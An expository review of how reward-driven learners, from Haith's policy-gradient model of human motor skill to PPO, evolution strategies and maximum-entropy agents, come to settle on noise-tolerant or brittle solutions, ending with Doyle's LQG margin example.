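The skittles model has two adjustable parameters for the aim and three for the noise. Haith used the same learning rate for all five, and chose it so that the model learned at about the same pace as people. The order in which the model's throws change is therefore some evidence for it, but its pace is not.

The model's aim moved first, towards more successful throws. Its noise then shrank and lined up with the good region of the map more gradually. Haith divided the model's errors into costs for tolerance, noise and covariation in blocks of 60 throws, and compared them with those of nine people from earlier research by Sternad's group. The curves looked much alike, with the tolerance cost falling early and the other two falling more slowly.

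The main difference was that the model's tolerance cost fell more slowly than people's. Haith attributes this to the model starting with a random aim, whereas people have some idea of how a ball on a string will swing. This is plausible, but it also means that the model is worst at explaining the first part of human improvement, when tolerance changes most.

Results from people are also inconsistent on noise. Participants' noise cost fell gradually in Haith's comparison but hardly changed in Abe and Sternad's six-day experiment. A model that always learns to reduce its noise fits Haith's participants better than Abe and Sternad's.

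eLife's public reviews of the model raise a more general doubt about the fit. One reviewer points out that people in these tasks get closer to the goal and become less variable, and that a Gaussian policy with an adjustable mean and covariance can hardly fail to reproduce this once someone has fitted it to the data. The same reviewer notes that people could see their spatial errors in all three tasks. They could have worked out from the errors how to change their movements, without needing anything like a policy gradient.

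### Moving the aim or steadying the hand

The model's tolerance cost can fall just because its throws scatter less, even if they are no more forgiving. For example, the rectangle with sides (4, 0.25) has a tolerance cost of 0.141 when cutting errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, but 0.017 when the standard deviation is 0.035. The skittles model changes its aim and its noise together, so its tolerance cost curves do not show how much more forgiving its throws have become.

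How far such a learner travels along the solution manifold depends on how quickly it learns to reduce its noise. Let the two sides of the rectangle have separate variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, each with its own update, and leave out the orientation. On the curve $ab=1$, errors in the short side contribute $A=\sigma_b^2a^2$ to the average loss, and errors in the long side contribute $B=\sigma_a^2b^2$. If $\rho$ is the learning rate of the noise divided by that of the aim, and $s=\tfrac12\ln(a/b)$ is again the position along the curve, the average updates are

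$$\frac{ds}{dt}=-\frac{2(A-B)}{a^2+b^2},\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_b^2}=\rho\,(A-B).$$

The imbalance $A-B$ drives both changes. The learner moves towards the square, but it also steadies its cuts on the short side, and that weakens the push. The movement stops once the two contributions are equal. Dividing one equation by the other gives the stopping point for a learner that starts with equal errors at $s_0$:

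$$8s=\rho\left(\sinh 2s_0-\sinh 2s\right).$$

From (4, 0.25), a learner with equal rates stops at about (2.09, 0.48). If it learns its noise five times more slowly than its aim, it reaches (1.21, 0.83). Both learners end with almost no noise or loss. But if errors of 0.1 return on both sides, the first has an average loss of 0.046 and the second 0.022, compared with 0.020 for the square, so slower noise reduction gives a more robust result. The stopping points are the same whether the cost is the error in area or that error squared, because on the curve both averages depend only on $A+B$.

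The choice of units has a similar effect. If the rectangle learner measured its cuts in units of their starting spread of 0.1, as the skittles model does with angle and speed, its aim would move 100 times more slowly relative to its noise. It would stop at about (3.97, 0.25), almost where it began. So two policy-gradient learners with the same reward and the same starting noise can differ greatly in how robust their solutions are. This example doesn't predict where the skittles model ends up, because that model's starting scatter covers much of the map.

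People cannot eliminate their execution noise through practice, but in Haith's skittles simulation all the randomness is part of the policy, so the learner can in principle remove it. If Haith added a fixed amount of execution noise, the average update would follow the gradient of the reward averaged over both kinds of noise. Unlike in the reaching model of Therrien and colleagues, this average update would not weaken as the learner explored less, because the rule divides by the variance of the policy. But individual updates would become very erratic, because the learner would be crediting tiny deliberate deviations with results that came mostly from execution noise.

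Haith takes nearly the opposite view of human noise, suggesting that when people seem to execute a movement more precisely after practice, they may really be selecting their actions better. If better selection can reduce most of the variability in a practised movement, people have less reason to switch to forgiving solutions than the theory of fixed execution noise implies.

### Two hands on one cursor

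The second task was to steer a cursor with both hands, using an unfamiliar mapping. Moving the left hand forwards or backwards shifted the cursor sideways, and moving the right hand sideways shifted it forwards or backwards. Thirteen people practised this over several days.

The model's action had four dimensions, two for each hand. The average action varied smoothly with the target's direction, as a weighted sum of 31 overlapping bumps spaced around a circle, each about 25 degrees wide. The reward was minus the distance between cursor and target. Its running average also depended on the target's direction, so the model compared each attempt with others towards targets in similar directions.

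Starting from random weights, the model learned the task in about 2,500 trials, roughly as many as people needed. But it took about 1,000 of those trials to reach the performance people started with. Haith then used the early movements of each of the thirteen people to set the model's initial policy and its noise. With that start, the model's average error in initial direction fell along much the same curve as people's.

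He also split the error into bias, which is how far the average movement pointed away from the target, and variability around that average. Most of the human improvement came from lower variability, and so did the model's. To match the time course, however, he had to lower the learning rate for the noise to 0.02 while leaving the rate for the mean at 0.1. The model fits this task only if the noise shrinks more slowly than it would under the basic rule, which uses a single learning rate. In the rectangle example, the same five-to-one ratio took the learner most of the way to the square.

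The task cannot show whether learning favours robust solutions, because all of its solutions tolerate error equally well. It is redundant in that half of the possible hand movements have no effect on the cursor. But the cursor follows the other half in fixed proportion, so a one-centimetre slip has the same effect wherever the hands are.

### Steering through a channel

In the third task, people used their wrist to flick a cursor through a narrow semicircular channel. Over about 1,000 trials, the average path changed little, but the variation between attempts fell and more attempts stayed inside the channel. Researchers had attributed this improvement entirely to better execution.

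Haith modelled each movement as a planned sequence of six points, with the hand heading for a new one every 130 milliseconds. The policy had 24 parameters: two coordinates for each point and a variance for each coordinate. Haith again chose the learning rate, 0.2, to match the human time course. Averaged over 100 simulated experiments, the model's success rate rose steadily across eight blocks of 120 trials, much as people's did.

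This simulation had more of the answer built in than the other tasks did. The planned points began evenly spaced along the middle of the channel, with enough noise to match people's early performance. The reward penalised distance from the middle, jerky movement, and missing or overshooting the end, rather than depending only on whether the cursor stayed inside. The middle is the safest place to be because it leaves room on both sides, but the model started there and earned more for being there even without noise. The simulation therefore shows only that a policy-gradient rule can make movements steadier. eLife's second reviewer finds this application somewhat forced, because the simulation needs several intermediate targets and an explicit reward for smoothness to produce a curved path. The reviewer also questions the underlying model of arm control, which applies mainly to slow movements.

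### How much the score reveals

The model's reward is always on a continuous scale. In skittles, a miss of 20 centimetres gets a higher reward than a miss of 30, though neither knocks the skittle down. Haith argues that people's learning may depend on a similar internal grading, with prizes for a hit only modulating it. He reports that the basic pattern of learning remained when he replaced distance with squared distance.

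The two versions differ in how strongly they favour tolerance when the noise is small. If errors are roughly Gaussian, the average distance from the goal is about 0.8 times their standard deviation. For cutting errors of 0.1, the average error in area is 0.11 for the square and 0.32 for the strip (4, 0.25). Halving the noise halves the gap between them, whereas with squared error the gap would shrink to a quarter. As the noise falls, the incentive to prefer the square therefore stays noticeable for longer if the reward is based on distance.

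People can learn from a graded score without seeing their error. In *Behavioral experiments on reinforcement learning in human motor control* (Hoffmann, Theodorou and Schaal, 2008), people moved a pen through a target while a hidden bias and random noise shifted its path. After each movement, they saw only a penalty, the squared distance from the target up to a fixed maximum. They learned to correct the bias, and could learn different corrections for three directions at once. When the penalty rose gently with distance, they learned slowly. When it rose steeply, most attempts received the maximum penalty, and people explored for longer before they began to improve. A narrow region of low penalty is hard to find from the score alone, which gives learners another reason to end up in broad ones, besides the effect of noise on the average penalty.

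With hit-or-miss feedback, people also tend to vary their movements more after a failure. Haith says the basic rule does not predict this, and suggests that it may be peculiar to tasks with binary feedback, where a single outcome gives so little information about which way is better that a wider search helps. The second reviewer objects that the rule can raise the variance, as it did after the second throw above, but that rise was half a per cent and happened because the bad throw was close to the aim. After a bad throw far from the aim, the noise shrinks. Explaining why people explore more after a failure, regardless of its distance from the aim, would need an additional rule, such as the one in Hill and colleagues' model, where exploration happens only after a miss.

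The rule also assumes that the learner knows how each action deviated from its aim. The second reviewer calls the simplest form of policy gradient non-biological because it needs both a noisy and a clean version of every action. This objection matters because the unaware people in Manley and colleagues' arc experiment seem to have learned from very little of their own variation in direction.

Haith thinks people have little need for conscious thought after the first stage of practice, because his model lags behind them mainly at the beginning. But people in his tasks could see what they had to get right. He allows that conscious thought can also set the standard by which learners judge their attempts. For example, a professional golfer would be disappointed with a shot that pleases a beginner. Making the reward stricter as the learner improves might speed up learning.

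eLife published the paper in March 2026 as a preprint with reviews, and Haith had not revised it at that point. In the assessment printed with Haith's paper, the editors call the study valuable and its evidence convincing. They also conclude that it falls short of a general theory, because it does not specify when the framework gives new insight or predictions. Neither does it test whether learning carries over to new conditions, an omission the second reviewer raises. For robustness, that is the larger gap. A model can reproduce every learning curve without revealing whether the learner would cope with a heavier ball or a different target.

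### Averaging past successes

Policy gradient is not the only way to learn from a score. Hoffmann, Theodorou and Schaal (2009), in *Human optimization strategies under reward feedback*, found that a different rule described people better. They call it reward-weighted averaging: the next aim is the average of past actions, with each action counted in proportion to its reward,

$$\mu_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sum_i r_i\,a_i}{\sum_i r_i}.$$

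If reaches to 0, 2 and 4 centimetres earned rewards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the next aim is their reward-weighted average, 3 centimetres. This rule has no learning rate, and the new aim always stays within the range of actions already tried. A gradient step can leave that range, so one lucky or unlucky trial can move the aim too far. Haith caps the change in the mean on each trial for a similar reason.

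Hoffmann and colleagues used two tasks. In one, twelve people moved a stylus across a line to find a hidden target point, and the length of a coloured bar showed how close they had come. In the other, eight different people played a kind of billiards, choosing where to start and which direction to strike, and could see only whether the ball went into the pocket. Average reward rose in both tasks. The researchers concluded from simulations and theoretical analysis that averaging is the more robust method at the level of movement variance people show. "Robust" here describes the learning process, and the movement people end up with may or may not be robust.

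Averaging still favours noise-tolerant solutions. If the past actions come from one Gaussian policy and there are many of them, the rule amounts to

$$\mu_{\text{new}}\approx\mu+\Sigma\,\nabla\ln J(\mu),$$

where $J$ is the smoothed reward. The aim climbs the same landscape as under policy gradient, but the size of its steps depends on the noise. For small independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the drift along the solution manifold is proportional to $\sigma^4$ instead of $\sigma^2$, so halving the standard deviation makes it sixteen times slower. If Hoffmann and colleagues are right about people, a steady-handed person would have even less tendency to move to a more forgiving throw than the policy-gradient model suggests.

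Both rules also predict the results of other experiments. In *The gradient of the reinforcement landscape influences sensorimotor learning*, Cashaback, Lao and colleagues (2019) studied how people adjust the direction of a reach when the chance of reward depends on it. Their shorter abstract, *The reinforcement landscape influences sensorimotor learning*, reports that people learned faster when that chance changed more steeply, and that when it rose in both directions, they tended to move in the steeper one. This tendency could lead people to a less forgiving solution, because the slope that rises fastest from where they start may not lead to the broadest peak.

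Policy gradient may also describe how people adjust the way they learn. *Human Strategy Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning Resembles Policy Gradient Ascent*, by Xiong, Ji-An, Wilson and Mattar, examined four bandit tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs. The paper tracked quantities such as how quickly each person updated their expectations, and found that these shifted in directions that raised expected reward, consistent with policy-gradient ascent. However, the tasks only involved choosing between a few options, so people had no movements to carry out and no slips in execution to tolerate.

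A direct comparison would give people and trained agents the same redundant task. *A computer mouse-based throwing task* (Nalepka, Schell and colleagues, 2022) describes a suitable one, a version of skittles that runs in Unity, a program for making games, and is played with an ordinary mouse. It reproduced key findings from the laboratory version. Nalepka and colleagues planned to train reinforcement-learning agents in the same environment, but they do not appear to have published any results from agents. Researchers could train agents with fixed noise, with noise the agent can learn to reduce, or with no noise, and see where on the map each one settles.

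## Do neural-network agents trained on reward reach flat, forgiving regions?

The skittles model had five adjustable numbers, or parameters. A neural network that controls a simulated robot has thousands or millions, so nobody can draw its reward surface on a chart. Researchers change a trained network's parameters slightly and measure how much reward it loses. If the loss is small, the network lies in a flat region. Such a network tolerates small changes to its parameters, but a robot in use is more likely to encounter a motor that responds late, a heavier load or a slippery floor.

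### From flat parameters to tolerant actions

Lee and Yoon try to connect the two kinds of tolerance. Let $R(\theta)$ be the expected return, the total reward an agent collects in an attempt, with later rewards counting less. They call a maximum $\theta^*$ flat with radius $E$ if

$$R(\theta^*+\epsilon)=R(\theta^*)\quad\text{for every change } \|\epsilon\|\le E,$$

and if some larger change lowers the return. A policy is action-robust with radius $\Delta$ if its return stays the same when something shifts each action by up to $\Delta$, and some larger shift lowers it. Both definitions require the return not to change at all, which is never true on a smoothly rounded peak, so in practice "the same" has to mean "within a small margin".

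Their proposition says that a flat maximum gives an action-robust policy, with

$$\Delta \le \|J\|\,E + O(E^2).$$

Here $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the policy's average action with respect to its parameters. The proof assumes a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread, so changing the parameters by $\epsilon$ shifts the average action by about $J\epsilon$. If the return doesn't change, the policy is robust to that shift.

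This argument covers only the shifts in actions that a small change in the parameters can produce. It doesn't cover separate errors at each step, because one parameter change shifts all the actions in a fixed pattern. The inequality also gives an upper bound on the tolerance, but a guarantee would need a lower bound.

The ceiling can be misleading, because a more brittle rectangle can have a higher one. Suppose the policy stores the logarithms of the two sides, and we accept an error in area of up to 0.14. Every rectangle then has the same flat radius, about 0.1. For the square, the ceiling on $\Delta$ is 0.1, and the square does tolerate cutting errors of that size. For the strip with sides (4, 0.25), the largest entry of $J$ is 4, so the ceiling is 0.4, but the strip tolerates errors of only about 0.035.

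Lee and Yoon treat a change in dynamics as a disturbance of the reward, reasoning that the same action now leads to a different state and so to a different reward. But a heavier robot may also reach states it never visited in training. A flatness measure averages over the states the policy normally visits, so it contains little information about these new ones. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether flat policies still perform well under changed dynamics.

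### A training step that looks for flatness

Lee and Yoon started from PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. They added sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a technique from supervised learning. Before each update, the program estimates which small parameter change would harm the reward most. It computes the gradient at the changed parameters, then applies it to the original ones. SAM penalises roughly the worst drop in reward within a fixed distance of a solution, whereas random parameter noise penalises the average drop around it.

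In the first demonstration, an agent had to reach a goal past two obstacles with a narrow gap between them. Plain PPO took the shortest path, close to the obstacles, while PPO with SAM kept a wider margin. The main tests used three simulated robots that learn to move forwards: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Lee and Yoon trained both agents without disturbances, then tested them with noisy actions, a heavier torso or a more slippery floor, and repeated each experiment five times. The table gives the share of its undisturbed return that each agent kept, with plain PPO first and PPO with SAM second.

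| Disturbance during testing | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 31% / 76% | 46% / 61% | 12% / 40% |
| Torso 20% heavier | 80% / 95% | 48% / 100% | 16% / 102% |
| Friction 12% lower | 101% / 100% | 51% / 78% | 95% / 101% |

Lee and Yoon also tested RARL, which trains a second agent to disturb the first. RARL kept 92 to 99 per cent of its return with the heavier torso, about as much as PPO with SAM, but it kept less than PPO with SAM on Hopper and Walker2d when friction fell. RARL took 2,411 seconds to reach a return of 3,000 on Hopper, compared with 590 for PPO with SAM and 547 for plain PPO.

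The agents with SAM also earned more when nothing disturbed them, for example 6,523 against 4,758 on HalfCheetah. They may have learned the task better, so these results don't compare forgiving and brittle solutions of equal value. Two smaller tasks come closer, because undisturbed agents of both kinds scored 500 at balancing a pole on a cart and 200 at landing a simulated spacecraft. When Lee and Yoon disturbed the choice of action, plain PPO lost 36 points on the first task and 25 on the second, while PPO with SAM lost 19 and 12. SAM roughly halved the drop in score, though these tasks are easy and the drop was small even without it.

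A second set of robot experiments used TRPO, the forerunner of PPO. With action noise, SAM helped about as much as before. The printed results for plain TRPO with changed mass and friction match those for PPO to the last digit, so they can't count as a replication.

Lee and Yoon tested reward robustness by adding random noise to the rewards during training and then testing the agents without it. On HalfCheetah, training on noisy rewards instead of clean ones lowered plain PPO's score by 1,132 points and the score of PPO with SAM by 540. The disturbance was mild because the noise averaged zero, so the agents still had the right goal.

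Other researchers have since applied SAM to safe exploration (*SHAPO*, 2026), learning from corrupted recordings (*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, 2025), and language models (*Flat-RLVR*, 2026).

### Where ordinary training ends up

Plain PPO serves as a control for whether reward alone leads to flat regions, because it had the same reward and settings as the version with SAM but no step that looked for flatness. Lee and Yoon measured the curvature of the reward surface in its steepest direction after training. Plain PPO ended at much sharper solutions than PPO with SAM on two of the three robots. The curvature was about 15,200 without SAM and 276 with it on HalfCheetah, 7,240 and 272 on Walker2d, and 131 and 81 on Hopper.

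This fits the earlier calculations with rectangles. The policy network in these experiments also set the size of the action noise, so PPO could increase reward by reducing that noise instead of moving to a flatter region.

The Hopper result makes it harder to attribute all of SAM's benefit to flatness. SAM reduced the curvature there by a factor of only 1.6, but with a heavier torso the agent kept all of its return, compared with 48 per cent without SAM. The curvature in one direction may describe the region poorly, or SAM may help in some other way.

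Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, took trained PPO policies, applied one more update to each based on a random batch of experience, and recorded the return. They repeated this for each policy with many different batches. If the returns vary widely, the policy sits in a region where one ordinary update can ruin it. The standard deviation of the return was 799 points on Walker2D, compared with 234 on Hopper, 265 on HalfCheetah and 106 on Ant.

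They then changed the critic, the part of PPO that predicts future reward, so that it predicted the whole range of possible returns. The agent received less credit for actions whose predicted returns had heavy tails, meaning extreme outcomes were relatively likely. This cut the standard deviation to 196 on Walker2D and 58 on Hopper, with similar average returns, so ordinary PPO had not found the more stable solutions that existed at about the same value. On HalfCheetah, plain PPO was already the most stable of the methods, and the change raised the standard deviation to 413.

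Lee and Yoon found PPO's sharpest solutions in HalfCheetah. The two studies used different simulators and measures, and a surface can be steep in its worst direction without being steep in the directions that updates usually take. Anyone who claims that a policy is flat therefore has to specify which parameter changes the claim covers.

Older plots of reward surfaces also give mixed evidence. *Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022) plotted the surfaces of 27 common environments and often found cliffs, where the return drops suddenly along the direction of the policy gradient. A2C, an older method, often stepped off them, while PPO avoided them. This is evidence that PPO's small steps help it keep what it has learned, but a learner that avoids falling off a cliff can still end up near one. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found that the peaks reached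 by policy optimisation, unlike those for planning a single sequence of movements, were almost spherical, which means they were about equally steep on all sides but could still be narrow.

### Disturbing the parameters throughout training

Evolution strategies perturb a network's parameters instead of its actions, so they should favour flat regions more directly than PPO does. Lehman and colleagues tested whether this made a difference in large networks as well as on simple landscapes. They trained networks with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk, using an evolution strategy, TRPO or a genetic algorithm, which copies the best networks with small random mutations. They then picked ten networks from each method that all scored about 6,000.

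They then made 1,000 copies of each network, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to all the weights of each copy, and divided the median score of the copies by the original score. The networks from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their score than those from the other two methods. Since all three started from about the same score, this comparison is fairer than the robot experiments with SAM.

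The evolution strategy had also trained with noise of exactly this size, so the test measured its robustness to a disturbance it had been trained on. The genetic algorithm had trained with noise about nine times smaller, because larger mutations destroyed its solutions, which suggests that noise-tolerant networks were uncommon among those that could walk. TRPO's networks were more robust than the genetic algorithm's even though TRPO never perturbs parameters at random, so some tolerance can arise without direct selection for it.

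Another weakness of the test is that the noise had the same absolute size for every network. Noise of 0.02 is a smaller proportional change to a large weight than to a small one, so a network might seem robust just because its weights are large.

In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by scaling the noise to the size of the weights in each layer. They increased it until half of the perturbed copies could no longer solve the task, and used that amount of noise as the width of the region. Evolution strategies reached wider regions than PPO in every setting they measured. PPO's regions were just as narrow when measured in the directions its own updates take.

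The genetic algorithm came second for width, ahead of PPO, although it had done worse than TRPO in the humanoid experiment. The difference may arise because Nisioti and colleagues measured the average of all the networks in the algorithm's population, while Lehman and colleagues measured individual networks. If the members of a population surround a good region, their average may lie nearer its centre than any single member does.

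Lehman and colleagues left open whether networks that tolerate parameter noise also tolerate other disturbances. Nisioti and colleagues provide some evidence that they do. Their agents went through twenty tasks in a row or switched back and forth between two. The changes between tasks included shifted observations, altered physics and reversed actions. After a switch, before any new training, evolution strategies had the highest return in ten of fourteen settings, and in eight of them they significantly beat every gradient-based method.

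The researchers also measured what share of slightly perturbed copies of a network could solve both the current task and the next one. Methods with a larger share also better balanced learning new tasks with remembering old ones, as one would expect if wide regions for different tasks overlap. But this is only a correlation, and the methods also differed in other ways. When two tasks alternated, an agent could also do well after a switch because it had already practised that task.

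An evolution strategy can also get stuck when it is far from any useful alternative. In two of the simple control tasks, reversing the actions left all the perturbed copies with nearly the same score. The method had too little difference in score to guide it and never learned the second version of the task. The genetic algorithm, whose networks were spread more widely, learned both versions.

### Paying the agent to stay random

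A designer can also stop an agent from becoming too steady by paying it for random actions. The usual measure of randomness is entropy, which is zero when the agent always takes the same one of several actions and highest when it takes them all equally often. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal H(\pi_t)\right],$$

where $\mathcal H(\pi_t)$ is the entropy of the policy's choice at step $t$ and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

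Whether this bonus favours noise-tolerant solutions depends on how freely the agent can shape its noise. If the rectangle learner, with $\alpha=0.02$, must use the same standard deviation for both cuts, the best value is about 0.1 at the square and 0.035 at the strip. The learner loses about 0.02 of reward in either place, but the entropy of bell-curve noise rises with the logarithm of its standard deviation, so the bonus is 0.042 higher at the square. The learner therefore has an incentive to move to the square for as long as the bonus remains.

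Suppose the learner can choose a separate standard deviation for each side. On the strip, it can use 0.4 for the long side and 0.025 for the short one, which gives exactly the same reward and bonus as the square. Every rectangle on the manifold has a pair of standard deviations that does this, so the learner gains nothing by moving from one rectangle to another. It still acts randomly, but it puts most of the randomness on the side where errors reduce the reward least. If something other than the learner adds equal errors of 0.1 to both sides, the strip still loses eight times as much reward as the square.

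Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that an entropy bonus does protect against certain disturbances. Their first theorem concerns an adversary that changes the rewards after seeing the policy. For a single choice among a few actions and $\alpha=1$, it amounts to

$$\min_{\tilde r}\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde r]=\mathbb{E}[r]+\mathcal H(\pi)-\epsilon,$$

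where the adversary may pick any rewards $\tilde r$ that satisfy

$$\log\sum_a e^{\,r(a)-\tilde r(a)}\le\epsilon .$$

Because of the exponential, lowering any one reward by a lot uses up much of the budget $\epsilon$. The budget doesn't depend on the policy, so the policy with the highest reward plus entropy also has the highest worst-case reward.

One of their examples has two actions, worth 2 and 1. The adversary's budget is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, which is just enough for the original rewards to be among its options. An agent that always takes the first action earns 2 normally, but the adversary can push its reward down to about 1.31. The maximum-entropy agent takes the first action 73 per cent of the time. It earns only 1.73 normally, but the adversary can't push its reward below 1.62.

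The second theorem covers changed dynamics and needs more assumptions. Rewards must be positive, and the agent must train on a more pessimistic reward,

$$\bar r=\frac{1}{T}\log r+\mathcal H[s'\mid s,a],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and the last term measures how unpredictable the next state $s'$ is. Maximising this reward plus the entropy bonus raises a lower bound on the agent's performance under a range of altered dynamics. The range excludes dynamics that make a transition very unlikely if it was common in training. When the actions are discrete, the budget for such changes is at least the policy's total entropy over the attempt, so a more random policy has protection against larger changes.

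If the world is equally unpredictable everywhere, the designer can leave out the last term of $\bar r$. Otherwise, the designer must know the dynamics to compute it. Eysenbach and Levine stress that the guarantee does not apply to the reward the agent trains on. They also caution that maximum-entropy agents may not be robust to the sets of disturbances used in other work on robust control.

Their experiments suggest that much of the protection comes from learning varied behaviour. In one, a simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal before the researchers put an obstacle in the way. An agent trained without the bonus always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum-entropy agent used many routes, and some of them still worked. In a task of inserting a peg into a hole, both agents succeeded almost every time when the hole moved slightly. When the researchers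 moved it 1.5 or 2 centimetres in the most damaging direction, only the maximum-entropy agent succeeded, and with larger shifts neither did.

Each route may be as brittle as before, but an agent that knows several can still cope with a new obstacle. This protection lasts only while the agent keeps varying its behaviour. When the researchers pushed the puck aside mid-attempt, only the agent with the largest entropy bonus coped with bigger pushes.

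Random actions alone were not enough for robustness, either. In a navigation task, an agent trained without the entropy bonus could get around a new obstacle once noise was added to its actions, but it also strayed into penalized areas. The maximum-entropy agent had learned to act precisely near those areas and more randomly elsewhere, much like the rectangle learner with a separate standard deviation for each side.

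### What remains after the bonus ends

An entropy bonus can have a lasting effect even if the designer removes it early. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents to control two chaotic systems, the Lorenz system (a simple model of convection) and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation (which describes unstable waves). They trained ten agents with each of five starting values of the bonus, including zero. The bonus shrank steadily and reached zero after a quarter of the training, so all the agents had the same objective for the rest.

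The researchers then added noise, absent in training, to the agents' observations. Agents that had started with a moderate bonus lost less performance than agents that never had one. Larger bonuses helped further on the Lorenz system, but the largest bonus made agents less robust again on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation.

This fits the earlier result on annealing, but the experiment doesn't show that the agents had moved to flatter regions of the reward surface. As a stand-in for flatness, the researchers used Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities of actions respond to the parameters. For a Gaussian policy with one action, it comes to

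$$\frac{\|J\|^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $J$ again describes how the average action responds to the parameters. The value can fall because the policy has become smoother or simply because its actions have remained more random. More robust agents tended to have lower values, while in Lee and Yoon's inequality a smaller $J$ lowers the ceiling on robustness. Neither quantity can replace a direct measurement of how much reward an agent loses when something disturbs it.

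None of these experiments compares fading noise with persistent noise in otherwise identical agents whose final solutions earn equal reward when undisturbed. The experiments on chaotic systems show that some robustness can remain after early randomness fades, but not how much more robust the agents would have been if the bonus had stayed.

### When success needs precision

A preference for forgiving solutions hurts performance when the best solutions are narrow. Kim, Kirjonen and Hämäläinen (2022), in *Learning High-Risk High-Precision Motion Control*, studied this in simulated billiards. A walking robot can often correct a bad step with the next one, but a billiards player can't change a shot after hitting the ball, and an error of one or two degrees can ruin it. In the simplest version of the task, the agent saw the position of the cue ball and chose only the angle of the shot. It earned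 about 1 point for pocketing the target ball and very little otherwise.

Kim and colleagues could plot the whole reward surface, with the ball's position on one axis and the angle on the other. Successful shots formed narrow ridges, some of them broken. Most positions allowed several good shots, because the player can aim for different pockets or bounce the ball off the sides.

Kim and colleagues first tried soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used maximum-entropy method, but its shots stayed too random to follow the ridges. They think the entropy bonus may be the reason, and a rough calculation shows how it could be. Suppose a shot succeeds if its angle is within one degree of perfect. An agent whose angles have a standard deviation of five degrees then succeeds 16 per cent of the time, and one with half a degree succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Narrowing the spread this much lowers the bonus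 by $\alpha\ln 10$, or about $2.3\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the bonus's weight. If a hit earns a reward of 1, the steadier aim gives a higher total only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.35. Above that, training favours the wider spread even if the agent could learn to shoot precisely.

PPO failed for a different reason. It learned to aim quite precisely, but its aim jumped between ridges as the ball's position changed, and it missed from some positions. A policy with a single bell curve must pick one shot for each position. Where a ridge ends, the policy has to switch to another, and it is hard to train a neural network to switch suddenly in exactly the right place. PPO's failure is therefore weak evidence, weaker than SAC's, about how much favouring tolerant solutions hurts performance.

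The researchers solved the simple version with a new method that learned only from shots that did better than expected and could keep several candidate shots for each position. The method also reduced its noise in stages. Each candidate's spread stayed wide while its average angle moved towards a ridge, and could shrink only afterwards. The agent then learned which candidate to use from each position. This schedule improved the results, but it also delayed the choice between candidates, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from reducing the noise. When the ball's position and the shot each had a second dimension, the agent succeeded about 75 per cent of the time after 72 hours of training.

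Evolution strategies also lose reward by smoothing over narrow peaks. Nisioti and colleagues found that gradient-based methods earned more reward on HalfCheetah than evolution strategies did, even when the task never changed. They attribute this to finely tuned solutions that a population of perturbed networks can't maintain. SAM has a similar limit. On Hopper, Lee and Yoon found that a search radius of 0.01 worked best, while 0.05 and 0.1 made training unstable and sharply reduced the return.

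Even with precise aim, the billiards agent still preferred some ridges to others. By the end of training, it had stopped using the broken ridges in the middle of the chart and relied on the long, continuous ones, where a small change in the ball's position required only a small change in the shot.

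## When does an agent with a high average reward still break?

The billiards agent practised from many ball positions, so its average score depended on how well it coped with all of them. The average does not measure how an agent handles disturbances that never occur in training. A policy that earns a high average under noise, even one in a flat region of the reward surface, can still fail when the dynamics change or an opponent looks for its weaknesses. It can also fail when the rewarded goal no longer appears with something that always accompanied it in training.

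### An optimal controller with almost no margin

Control engineers encountered this problem long before neural networks were trained to walk. They want to keep a system near a target at low average cost while random forces push it and its sensors give noisy readings. If the system is linear, the cost quadratic and the noise Gaussian, they can calculate exactly the controller with the lowest average cost. In this linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, a filter estimates the system's state from a model of the system and the sensor readings, and a feedback rule turns the estimate into a command.

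Engineers had proved that a controller that reads the state directly stays stable even if its commands act somewhat more strongly or weakly than intended. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that no such guarantee remains when the controller has to estimate the state.

His example has two quantities, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that grow without limit unless the controller acts:

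$$\dot x_1 = x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot x_2 = x_2+m\,u+w,\qquad y=x_1+v .$$

The controller receives only the reading $y$ and sends the command $u$. The random push $w$ has intensity $\sigma$, and the sensor noise $v$ has intensity 1. The factor $m$ scales the command's effect, and the designer assumes it is exactly 1. The designer chooses the controller to minimize the long-run average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2+u^2$, where $q$ is the weight on deviations relative to effort.

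The best feedback rule multiplies the sum of the two estimates by $f=2+\sqrt{4+q}$. The best filter corrects each estimate by $d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$ times the error in its last prediction. Doyle shows that the system can be stable only if

$$m < 1+\frac{1}{df}.$$

Beyond that limit, the state grows exponentially. With $q=\sigma=60$, both $d$ and $f$ are 10, so a command that is just over 1 per cent too strong or about 7 per cent too weak destabilises the system. Larger values of $q$ and $\sigma$ can make the margin arbitrarily small. Since $d$ and $f$ are always above 4, the upper margin never exceeds a sixteenth, whatever the values of $q$ and $\sigma$.

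This controller has the lowest average cost under the noise. That average covers many different pushes $w$ but only one value of $m$, so the averaging did not improve the controller's margin. The push averages zero and doesn't depend on the command. An error in $m$ keeps the same sign, and its effect grows with the command, so the feedback can amplify it. The filter can't allow for the error because it assumes $m=1$ when it predicts the effect of each command.

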